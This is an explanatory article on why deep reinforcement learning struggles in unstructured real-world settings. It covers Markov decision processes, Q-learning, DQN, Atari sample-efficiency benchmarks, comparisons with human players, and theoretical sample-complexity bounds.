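# Why deep reinforcement learning has struggled in unstructured real-world environments

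## How deep reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error, without being shown the right actions, to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. After each action it receives a reward and observes the new situation, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earned more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. The ideas go back to animal psychology and the engineering theory of optimal control. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), dates the full joining of these traditions to 1989, when Chris Watkins developed the Q-learning algorithm.

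Deep reinforcement learning drew wide attention after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network design on seven Atari video games using only the screen images and the score. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. Controlling robots in kitchens, warehouses and streets has proved much harder. The usual explanation for that gap involves almost every part of the method, so this section first describes how the method works.

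### The decision problem

Sutton and Barto use a five-by-five grid. The agent stands on one cell and can move north, south, east or west. A move off the edge leaves it where it was and earns −1. Cells A and B are second and fourth from the left in the top row. Any move from A earns +10 and moves the agent straight down to the bottom row. Any move from B earns +5 and moves the agent straight down two rows. Every other move earns 0.

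This is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of the problem. It has five parts:

- a set of states $s$ (the 25 cells)
- a set of actions $a$ (the four moves)
- transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ (here always 0 or 1, though a slippery floor would give fractions)
- a reward for each transition
- a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later

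"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The grid cell meets this requirement, but a camera image often doesn't, since a picture of a closed drawer doesn't show what is inside. Problems where the agent sees only part of the state are called partially observed. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, calls solving them exactly "wildly intractable", so practitioners use approximations. Mnih and colleagues, for example, gave their network the last four screen frames instead of one.

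The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that repeatedly leaves A and walks straight back up the column collects 10 on every fifth step. Its return from A is $10 + 0.9^5 \times 10 + 0.9^{10} \times 10 + \dots$, or about 24.4. An agent that keeps returning to B collects 5 on every third step, for a return of about 18.5.

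The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Murphy interprets $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so the interaction lasts about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. In the grid, that is ten steps. For a machine that acts every tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives about 20 steps, or two seconds.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Two functions measure how good a policy is:

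$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

The value function is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Both depend on the policy. If the agent moves at random, cell A has a value of only 8.8, less than its immediate reward of 10, because the agent lands on the bottom row and keeps bumping into the edge. If the agent walks straight back to A, the cell has a value of 24.4.

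The value of a state equals the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. This relation is called the Bellman equation, and most of the learning methods use it. For example, under the random policy the centre cell is worth 0.7, and its four neighbours are worth 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. The neighbours' average is 0.75, which discounting reduces to 0.675, or 0.7 to one decimal place.

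### Learning without the rules

If the agent's designer knew the transition probabilities and rewards, and the grid were this small, a computer could simply solve for the best policy. Reinforcement learning is for the case where nobody has written them down. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, here 25 × 4 = 100 entries, and changes one entry after each step:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

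The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the old estimate moves towards the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$. The agent is on A and moves north. The target is $10 + 0.9 \times 0 = 10$, so $Q(\text{A}, \text{north})$ rises from 0 to 5. Later, the agent reaches the top-left corner, next to A, and moves east. The reward is 0, but the best entry at A is now 5, so the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and $Q(\text{corner}, \text{east})$ becomes 2.25.

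In the second update, the method learned from a step that gave no reward by bootstrapping, which means building its target from another of its own estimates. Bootstrapping is also slow. The correct values under the best policy are about 24.4 and 22.0, and the effect of the +10 reward has so far spread by only one cell.

The agent also has to find A. If it finds B early and then always takes the action with the highest estimate, it can circle B indefinitely and never learn that A gives more reward. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. This is called exploration, and it gives up some reward now for information that may lead to more reward later.

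A second family of methods skips the table of values and adjusts the policy directly. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and after an episode the basic update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

The policy gradient makes each action the agent took more probable in the state where it took it, in proportion to the return that followed. This suits motor control because the policy can output the mean and spread of a continuous command, whereas Q-learning has to search for the best of infinitely many actions. The policy can also learn to randomise its actions, which helps when the agent cannot tell situations apart. Sutton and Barto give the example of a corridor with three cells that look identical to the agent. Left and right are swapped in the middle cell, and each step earns a reward of −1. An agent that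 goes right 95% of the time scores below −44, and one that goes left 95% of the time scores below −82. Going right 59% of the time scores about −11.6.

The return $G_t$ is a noisy measure of an action's value because it depends on everything that happened after the action, including good luck and later mistakes. The method therefore needs many episodes to average out the noise. Actor–critic methods reduce the noise by training a value estimate (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor) and crediting an action only for doing better than the critic predicted.

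### From a table to a network

A table of Q-values is practical with 100 entries, but not with an entry for every possible sequence of Atari screens. A table also can't generalize, because each entry is updated separately. What the agent learns from one screen doesn't carry over to another that differs by a single pixel, and the table gives it no information about screens it hasn't seen. A neural network replaces the table with a function $Q(s,a;\theta)$ whose weights $\theta$ are shared across all states, so an update for one screen also changes the estimates for similar ones. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues takes four stacked 84 × 84 grey images as input and outputs one value for each available action. The games had between 4 and 18 actions.

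That sharing also means that an update to one estimate can unintentionally change others. Two techniques keep DQN's training stable.

The first is the replay buffer. DQN stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory of the most recent million frames and trains on random batches of 32. Each transition can contribute to many updates, and a batch no longer consists of near-identical consecutive frames. Replay also dampens a feedback loop between the policy and its training data by mixing transitions from many past versions of the policy. Without replay, if the network favours moving left, its training data come mostly from the left of the screen. When the preference flips, so do the data, and the weights can oscillate or diverge.

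DeepMind added a second device, the target network, in the version it published in 2015. The Q-learning target is computed partly from the network's own output, so each update also changes the target. DQN therefore keeps a frozen copy of the weights, computes targets from the copy, and refreshes it only after a set number of updates. Sutton and Barto report a test on five games with and without each device. The results varied by game, but either device alone improved scores significantly, and the two together improved them dramatically.

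### Whose experience, and what the agent builds from it

Replay works only because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from data that another policy gathered, including older versions of the agent's policy. On-policy methods learn only from what the current policy does and discard samples once the policy changes. The plain policy gradient and Sarsa are both on-policy. Sarsa is closely related to Q-learning, but its update uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum value over possible next actions.

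The choice affects the agent's behaviour as well as its use of data. In another of Sutton and Barto's grids, the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff, and stepping off carries a penalty of 100. Both methods acted at random 10% of the time. Q-learning learned the shortest route, so random steps occasionally sent the agent over the cliff. Sarsa's estimates took those random steps into account, so it learned a longer, safer path and earned more reward during training. In simulation a fall only lowers the reward, but falls during training can damage a real machine.

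Offline reinforcement learning goes further and learns from a fixed dataset, with no new interaction. This removes the danger of live trial and error, but it also means the agent can't test its guesses. If nobody in the recorded data ever stepped on cell A, the data doesn't show the +10.

Methods also differ in whether the agent learns how its environment works. Model-free methods, such as Q-learning and the policy gradient, learn values or policies directly from experience. Model-based methods first learn to predict the next state and reward, then use the predictions to plan or to generate practice data. Either kind can run online or offline, a division that the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses.

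A learned model can greatly reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. In a maze of 47 cells, Sutton and Barto compared plain Q-learning with an agent that also replayed imagined steps from a learned model after each real step. Plain Q-learning took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. The agent with the model took about five episodes with 5 imagined steps per real step, and three with 50. But the maze was deterministic, so the model could predict a move's result exactly after the agent had tried it once. In a different maze, a shortcut opened partway through, and the planning agent never found it because the shortcut wasn't in its model and more planning only reinforced the old route.

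### How it differs from supervised learning

Most of deep learning's early successes came from supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples that people have labelled with the correct answer. Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in ways that make each piece of data less useful.

The feedback scores the action the agent took but doesn't show which action was right. The label "cat" on a photograph rules out every other label, but a reward of 0 for moving east doesn't show what reward moving north would have brought, or even whether 0 is a good score. The agent has to try other actions to find out.

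Mnih and colleagues note that a reward may also come thousands of time steps after the action that led to it. The agent must then work out which of its earlier actions to credit.

In reinforcement learning, the training data depend on the policy. A classifier's training photographs stay the same however badly it performs, but a reinforcement learner that performs badly collects data mostly from situations that bad policies lead to. For example, a robot that cannot yet grasp a cup collects no data on holding one.

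### The argument in five premises

Unstructured environments are settings that nobody has arranged for the agent. Objects, conditions and goals vary, and nothing supplies the state, the reward or a fresh start. The standard account of why deep reinforcement learning has struggled in these environments rests on five premises.

1. *Deep reinforcement learning needs very many samples.* Murphy grants this of value-based and policy-search methods alike, and gives it as a reason to learn a model.
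2. *The need grows with the state, action and policy spaces and with the horizon.* The grid has 100 state–action pairs and a best loop of five steps. A household robot has camera images, continuous joint commands and chores that run to thousands of steps.
3. *Training is not guaranteed to settle on a good policy.* By Murphy's account, policy gradients provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, which may still be a poor one, and Q-learning with function approximation may diverge.
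4. *Unstructured environments supply samples slowly and at high cost.* A robot that makes ten decisions a second gathers at most 864,000 samples a day, and only if nothing breaks and nobody has to put the cup back on the table.
5. *The successes came where these conditions were relaxed.* An Atari emulator restarts at once, never wears out and reports the score.

The first and fourth premises describe an obstacle only in combination. Needing millions of samples is a problem when samples are slow to collect, so a remedy can either reduce the number needed or make them easier to collect. Unstable training is a separate problem that could persist even with unlimited data. The fifth premise is a claim about history. The pattern it describes fits the other four, but it would also appear if researchers had preferred games because they are convenient to work on and easy to score.

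## What sample efficiency means and how it is measured

The first premise was that deep reinforcement learning needs a great many samples. Testing that premise requires an exact definition and a point of comparison. A sample is one step of interaction with the environment, and a sample-efficient method needs few samples to learn. Researchers measure sample efficiency in two ways.

One way is to fix a score and count the samples a method needs to reach it. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, uses the definition

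$$\text{sample efficiency} = \frac{1}{\text{samples the method needs to reach a given score on a given task}}$$

so a method that gets there with half the samples is twice as efficient. The other way is to fix the number of samples and compare scores, as *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) does. Dorner prefers the first because twice the score may not mean twice the skill, and because an extra hundred points may be easy in one game and hard in another. But a fixed score gives no usable figure for a method that never reaches it.

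Under either definition, the result can depend on the cutoff the researcher chooses. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN in one agent and then removed them one at a time. One of the six makes the network learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average. Removing it made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, so a comparison that stopped at that point would have shown no benefit from this component. After that, the agent without it fell behind.

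### The Atari record

Atari sample counts are given in either frames or decisions, which are easy to confuse. The emulator runs at 60 frames a second, but DQN chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. The 2015 version of DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained for 50 million decisions per game, which is 200 million frames or about 38 days of play. Each of the 49 games had its own network, trained from scratch. A robot making ten decisions a second would need 58 days without a break to collect as many samples.

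To compare games with different scoring, researchers convert each score to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human player is 100%:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

The human here is a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours. Hessel and colleagues report the median across games because the mean depends heavily on a few games in which agents score many times higher than people.

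*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), a much-read critique by Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher then at Google Brain, uses these curves to compare algorithms with people. Rainbow passed a median of 100% after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play. The previous best method had needed 70 million frames, and DQN had not reached 100% after 200 million. Irpan notes that most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes.

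An agent with a median score of 100% can still be below human level on nearly half the games. Agent57, a 2020 system, needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to beat the human score on all 57 games in the standard set. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) cut that to 390 million frames, or 75 days. The human benchmark is also fairly modest, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues for comparing agents with human world records instead.

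Rising scores don't show how much efficiency improved, because researchers were also using more data. Dorner found that the largest number of frames used per game rose 450-fold after DQN, to 90 billion, and attributed roughly half the growth in the best scores to this increase. Efficiency also improved, with the number of frames needed to match DQN's median score halving about every 11 months.

### Samples, computation and time

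Sample efficiency is separate from compute efficiency (how much calculation training takes), wall-clock time (how long training takes) and final performance (how good the agent is at the end). For example, an agent called LASER scored very well after 200 million frames. But according to Dorner, its strong final score didn't make it more sample-efficient, because it improved so steadily during training.

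Dorner's figures for three other agents show how far samples and clock time can diverge. The play times follow from the frame counts.

| Agent | Frames per game | Equivalent play time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 38.6 days | 9.5 days |
| Ape-X (2018) | 22.8 billion | 12 years | 5 days |
| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 12 hours |

MuZero finished training in about a nineteenth of DQN's time but used a hundred times as many samples. Ape-X, described in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), got its speed by running 360 copies of the game at once. These feed a single learner, which gets through a billion frames in five to six hours. Using more samples to save time makes sense when another copy of the game costs almost nothing, but each extra robot has to be bought and maintained.

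Other methods make the opposite trade and use more computation to reduce the number of samples needed. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) trained an agent, SimPLe, mostly in a learned model of the game. It took about 100,000 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the learned model.

Methods can also be equally sample-efficient but need different amounts of computation. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports two agents that reach similar overall scores from the same 400,000 frames per game. On the game Breakout, one needed 17 hours on a graphics processor and the other needed 75.

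Samples also differ in how much an agent can learn from them. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that language models gain 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from the new reinforcement learning methods than from next-word prediction.

### The Atari 100k benchmark

Kaiser and colleagues also introduced Atari 100k, now the usual test of sample efficiency. It gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames or 1.85 hours of play per game. Atari agents usually get 500 times as much, according to *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022). Like Irpan, Kaiser and colleagues started from the gap between agents and human learners, and they wanted to know whether a learned model could narrow it. Earlier researchers had rarely tested their methods on so little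 data. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the limit roughly matches the two hours of practice that the human tester had.

In the benchmark's early results, SimPLe looked far more efficient than Rainbow, but much of that advantage came from Rainbow's settings. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for a million steps. When other researchers retuned it for fewer steps, each method was ahead in 13 of the 26 games.

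Results also vary by chance from run to run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) repeated the benchmark 100 times for each of several methods and found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, far more than is feasible for most research groups. For one method, using 5 runs instead of 100 shifted the median by about a third of that method's average lead over a rival.

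Scores also depend on which games the benchmark includes. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) tested its agent on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark and found them significantly harder than the 26 in it.

### How people learn the same games

The two-hour limit was long for a person learning a game. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play a game they had never tried. There were 71 players on Frostbite, 18 on Venture, and 19 each on Amidar and Stargunner. The researchers chose two games in which people outscore a fully trained Double DQN (an improved version of DQN) and two in which they don't. They told players only which keys to use.

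The human players beat random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes they passed the score that Double DQN reached after 115 hours, and in three of the four games they matched the professional tester within 15 minutes. The curves somewhat overstate the players' performance because they show each player's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average.

Players bring a lifetime of experience to a new game, so the comparison doesn't show whether people learn faster or start with more knowledge. To find out what helps, Tsividis and colleagues changed the conditions in Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. The average score in the first episode was 356 in the normal game and 417 when blurring made the animals unrecognisable, which was not a significant difference. It rose to 1,144 for players who had watched an 86-second video of a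 competent player, and to 1,848 for those who had read the manual. Learning how the game works beforehand therefore helped more than being able to recognise the animals. The researchers take this as a sign that people quickly build a model of the game and plan with it. The blurring was mild, though, and players could still recognise the water, the floes and the igloo.

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then made versions with different graphics or controls but the same underlying structure and shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version, and their only instruction was to finish as fast as possible.

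| Version | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Arrow keys reversed, or gravity turned sideways | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Objects with misleading appearances | 6.1 |
| Misleading empty space, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 |
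| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| All visual cues about objects removed | 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, against 3.3 in the original, and moved almost at random. The most useful cues were very general: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Recognising particular objects mattered less, but unlike in Frostbite, it did matter. A likely reason is that players could infer the goal from the key and the door. Nearly everyone fetched the key first in the original, but only 42 of 120 did so when it looked like a plain block.

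Dubey and colleagues also trained an agent, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. The agent took about 4 million actions in both versions. It did worse only when similar objects no longer looked alike, which roughly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute this to its network's design, which processes every part of an image in the same way and so has a little prior knowledge built in.

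Removing all the visual cues slowed people down about elevenfold in the large game. Roughly estimated, the same slowdown in the small game would mean about 33,000 actions, and the agent took more than 100 times as many. So visual knowledge explains part of the gap. The rest could come from a better way of learning or from other knowledge, since the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals.

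Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal, walked straight to her, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Researchers can also study the question by giving a program some of this knowledge. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared one such program, EMPA, with 300 people on 90 simple video games. EMPA starts with concepts such as objects, contact and goals. It works out each game's rules from what happens, and explores by bringing together kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch. The study measured learning efficiency by combining levels won with speed. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was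 more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and it described its guesses in part of the language the games were written in. But its built-in concepts weren't enough without a method that used them to decide what to try. When the researchers kept the concepts but switched EMPA's exploration to the ε-greedy rule, it failed badly on games that require a series of steps before a win.

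People also seem to learn something more general from their few minutes of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on 200 million frames and tested them on altered games, most of them easier than the originals. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents learn to watch the paddle. If the opponent stands still while the ball approaches, the agents play worse. Every type of agent did worse over the full set of changes. The 128 people in the study practiced an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes with scoring, and adapted far better than the agents to its altered version. A person and an agent can therefore score equally on the original game but have learned different things.

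### Is the inefficiency built in?

Irpan accepted that sample efficiency hardly matters where experience is easy to collect, as it is in games, but objected that in most real-world settings it isn't. He blamed the methods' need for so much data on their generality. An algorithm that assumes almost nothing about its problem has to learn from data what a programmer could have written in. The human studies support this explanation.

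An opposing argument is that the inefficiency mostly reflects a shortage of computing power. An agent can draw on experience from many places at once. The world's roughly 30 million Go players could produce as many games in a day as DeepMind's AlphaGo used in one stage of its training. An agent can also do most of its practice in a learned model of its environment. Meta-learning trains an agent on many varied tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, which can move still more of the learning from the real world to the computer. The robot hand Dactyl trained entirely in simulation and adapted to the real world within seconds.

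Go is the weakest of these examples, because millions of people already play it and a complete record of a game is just a list of moves. Nothing similar exists for household chores. The two sides are fairly close on the other points. Irpan also listed faster hardware, learned models and meta-learning as ways the field might progress, though he doubted that hardware would fix everything.

A more recent version of the dispute is about what to count as training. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects to comparing a self-driving system's training data with a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice, because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world. If those years count as training, the teenager should be compared with an agent that has also learned a great deal before it starts the task.

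Later Atari results support the compute argument. The agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* played for two hours and performed roughly as well as DQN did after 256 hours, although no agent had yet reached human level on all 26 games within two hours. These results don't test Irpan's point about real-world settings, because the agent played in an emulator.

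## How the size of state, action and policy spaces affects learning

The second premise was that the need for samples grows with the state, action and policy spaces. The number of policies matters much less than the numbers of states and actions, and even those can be misleading guides to how many samples are needed. A deterministic policy chooses one action for each state, so a problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions has $|A|^{|S|}$ of them. Ten states and four actions give $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 policies, and Sutton and Barto's 25-cell grid, also with four actions, has about $10^{15}$. Yet Q-learning handles that grid with a table of 100 entries, one for each pair of state and action.

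### The curse of dimensionality

The number of possible states and actions grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, a problem Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. A robot arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has $3^7$ = 2,187 possible actions. With 11 settings per joint, it has about 19.5 million. If the arm's state consists of the position and speed of each joint, and each of those 14 numbers can take ten values, there are $10^{14}$ possible states. An arm making ten decisions a second would need more than 300,000 years to visit each of them once.

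The number of possible inputs is a poor measure of how hard a task is to learn. DQN takes four 84 × 84 frames as input, which allow about $10^{68{,}000}$ combinations with 256 shades of grey. Almost all of these would look like static and never appear in a game, and an agent doesn't need to learn about situations it cannot reach.

### What learning with a table costs

The most exact results are for agents that keep a separate estimate for each state–action pair. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave the agent a simulator that it can query anywhere: it names any state and action and receives a random next state. Their method queries every pair equally often, records how often each next state comes up, and solves the estimated problem. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number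 of samples it needs is of order

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

They also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can do substantially better in the hardest problems of a given size.

The factor $|S||A|$ appears because the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities for each state-action pair separately. Halving $\varepsilon$, the tolerated error in the values, takes four times as many samples, because the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

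The remaining factor comes from the horizon, which is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the error at a single step can be that large too, and errors add up over the horizon. This simple argument gives a total error proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and a number of samples proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. Azar and colleagues reduced the exponent from four to three by showing that the variance of returns can't be at its maximum at every step.

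Their theorem is about estimating the Q-function. A policy that acts on slightly wrong estimates can fall short of the optimal value by more than the error in those estimates, so guaranteeing the policy's performance required further proof. Sidford and colleagues proved such a guarantee in 2018 for errors up to 1. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extended it to errors up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible value.

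For a problem with 10,000 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives $40{,}000 \times 10^6 = 4 \times 10^{10}$ samples, or a million per state-action pair. Values can reach 100, so this $\varepsilon$ allows the learned policy to fall short of optimal by up to 1% of the maximum value. Collecting the samples at ten a second would take about 127 years. The constants in Azar and colleagues' proof would raise the number of samples roughly a thousandfold at 95% confidence, though those constants are probably much larger than necessary.

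This figure is for the worst case, in which chance strongly affects what happens next. If an action always had the same result in a given state, one query per state-action pair would be enough, or 40,000 in total. However, a robot can't jump to any state directly, so it also has to use samples to get there.

The bound grows with the number of state-action pairs, not the number of policies, which here is about $10^{6{,}021}$. The agent's estimate of what happens after a given action in a given state helps it evaluate every policy that might take that action there, so it does not test policies one by one.

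The policy space can still matter when the agent searches only a limited set of policies, such as those a particular network can represent. Here, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound of order $C/\varepsilon^2$, even with a simulator. $C$ is the largest number of state–action pairs that the policies in the set can together reach at a single step of any deterministic problem. Each deterministic policy follows one path through such a problem, so $C$ can't exceed the number of policies, but it can be far smaller if many of them reach the same pairs.

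### When features are not enough

A household robot can't fill in a table, so it has to generalise. The simplest kind of function approximation to analyse describes each state–action pair by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and estimates the Q-function as a weighted sum:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$$

The agent now has to learn $d$ weights instead of $|S||A|$ table entries.

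In supervised learning with good features, the number of examples needed grows with the number of features $d$ rather than the number of possible inputs. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that good features don't guarantee this in reinforcement learning.

The proof uses a binary tree with $H$ levels. The agent starts at the top and goes left or right until it reaches one of $2^{H-1}$ end points. Only one end point has a reward, which makes this a version of the combination-lock problem. With no hints about where the reward is, the agent has to try a large share of the end points, and for $H = 50$ there are about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$.

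Next, Du and colleagues gave every state a random feature vector of length 1. In a space with enough dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two is close to 0. If the weights $\theta$ at each level equal the vector of the one state that leads to the reward, the weighted sum is 1 for that state and almost 0 for all others, which is nearly the correct Q-function. The features are good by the usual standard, but the agent can't find the right weights without first finding the reward.

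If the features can represent the Q-function to within an error $\delta$, the number of episodes needed is at least of order

$$\min\left\{|S|,\; 2^H,\; e^{d\delta^2/16}\right\}$$

For the 50-level tree and an error of 0.1, about 55,000 features are enough to make an exponential number of samples unavoidable. The result holds even if the agent knows every transition in advance and has to learn only the reward. It also holds for neural networks, in the sense that they include linear functions as a special case.

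Du and colleagues proved a similar bound for methods that learn a policy directly, even when a linear rule represents the best policy perfectly. But if the agent can watch an expert follow that policy, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially in quantities such as $d$ and $H$. The expert shows the agent which states matter, whereas an agent learning from reward doesn't know where its estimates need to be accurate.

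These results left open whether a perfect representation of the best policy's Q-function is enough for efficient learning. It is enough in fully deterministic problems, where a method from 2013 makes at most $d$ mistakes. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that it isn't enough in general, because the number of queries can grow exponentially with $d$ or $H$ even with a simulator.

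In their construction, every state offers a huge number of actions with nearly perpendicular feature vectors. The best action is the one whose vector equals the correct weights, but its advantage shrinks by a constant factor with every step towards the end of the episode. Rewards are the only random element in the problem, and they arrive only at the last step. By then the advantage is exponentially small, and random variation in the reward hides it.

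The construction has two unusual properties, and later work tested whether the result depends on them. One is its exponentially large number of actions. Weisz and Szepesvári (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, showed that the result still holds when the number of actions grows only like $d^{1/4}$ or $\sqrt{H}$, whichever is smaller. If the number of actions stays fixed and the optimal state values are linear in the features, a planner can succeed with polynomially many queries.

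The other difficulty is the best action's tiny advantage over the next best. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) removes it by assuming that the best action is clearly better in every state. This assumption makes the problem tractable with a simulator, but without one it stays exponentially hard, although the proof again uses exponentially many actions. In the paper's example, each step ends the useful part of the episode with a probability of at least one half. An agent that has to start from the beginning almost never reaches the last step, where it could learn which action is best, whereas a simulator can start it there. Being able to start from any state can therefore make learning exponentially easier, but physical systems rarely allow it.

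### What makes large problems learnable

These results show that good features alone do not guarantee sample-efficient learning in all large problems. Researchers have since looked for extra conditions under which the number of samples needed is polynomial and does not depend on the number of states.

Linear, or low-rank, dynamics is the most direct condition. The features must predict the transitions as well as the rewards:

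$$p(s'|s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s')$$

Here $\psi(s')$ is a list of $d$ numbers for each possible next state. Even if there are billions of states, only $d$ basic patterns determine where actions lead, and each action combines them in its own proportions. The Q-function of every policy is then linear in the features. In the tree, each of the exponentially many last moves leads somewhere different, so a small number of patterns can't describe them exactly.

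Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced a more general condition, Bellman rank, in 2017. It is defined using a table with one row for each policy and one column for each candidate Q-function. Each entry is the average amount by which the candidate violates the Bellman equation in the situations that the policy visits. The Bellman rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be calculated as weighted sums. If it is 10, a candidate's errors under ten well-chosen policies determine its errors under every policy. According to Du and colleagues, the rank is small in a wide range of problems, including those where a few hidden states generate complicated observations. But the general algorithm would take too much computation to run.

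Coverability, which doesn't depend on features, measures how well one fixed mixture of situations can represent everything that any policy might encounter. The coverability number is the factor by which even the best mixture under-represents some state–action pair. In the tree, a policy can go directly to any end point, but a single mixture has to divide its weight among all of them, so the number is at least $2^{H-1}$. Where the number is small, an agent with a suitable set of candidate value functions can learn efficiently. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) restates the main result, which is that over $K$ episodes, the total shortfall in reward grows only with the square root of $K$ times the coverability number.

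*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) proves that an agent can learn a good policy offline, from recorded data, with polynomially many samples and polynomial computation. The proof assumes that known features represent every policy's Q-function and that the data cover what those policies would do. If the features are slightly wrong, the guarantee allows an extra loss of up to $54H\sqrt{Cd}$ times the features' error, where $H$ is the number of steps, $d$ is the number of features, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the policies. With 50 steps, 100 features and $C = 10$, that limit is about 85,000 times the error.

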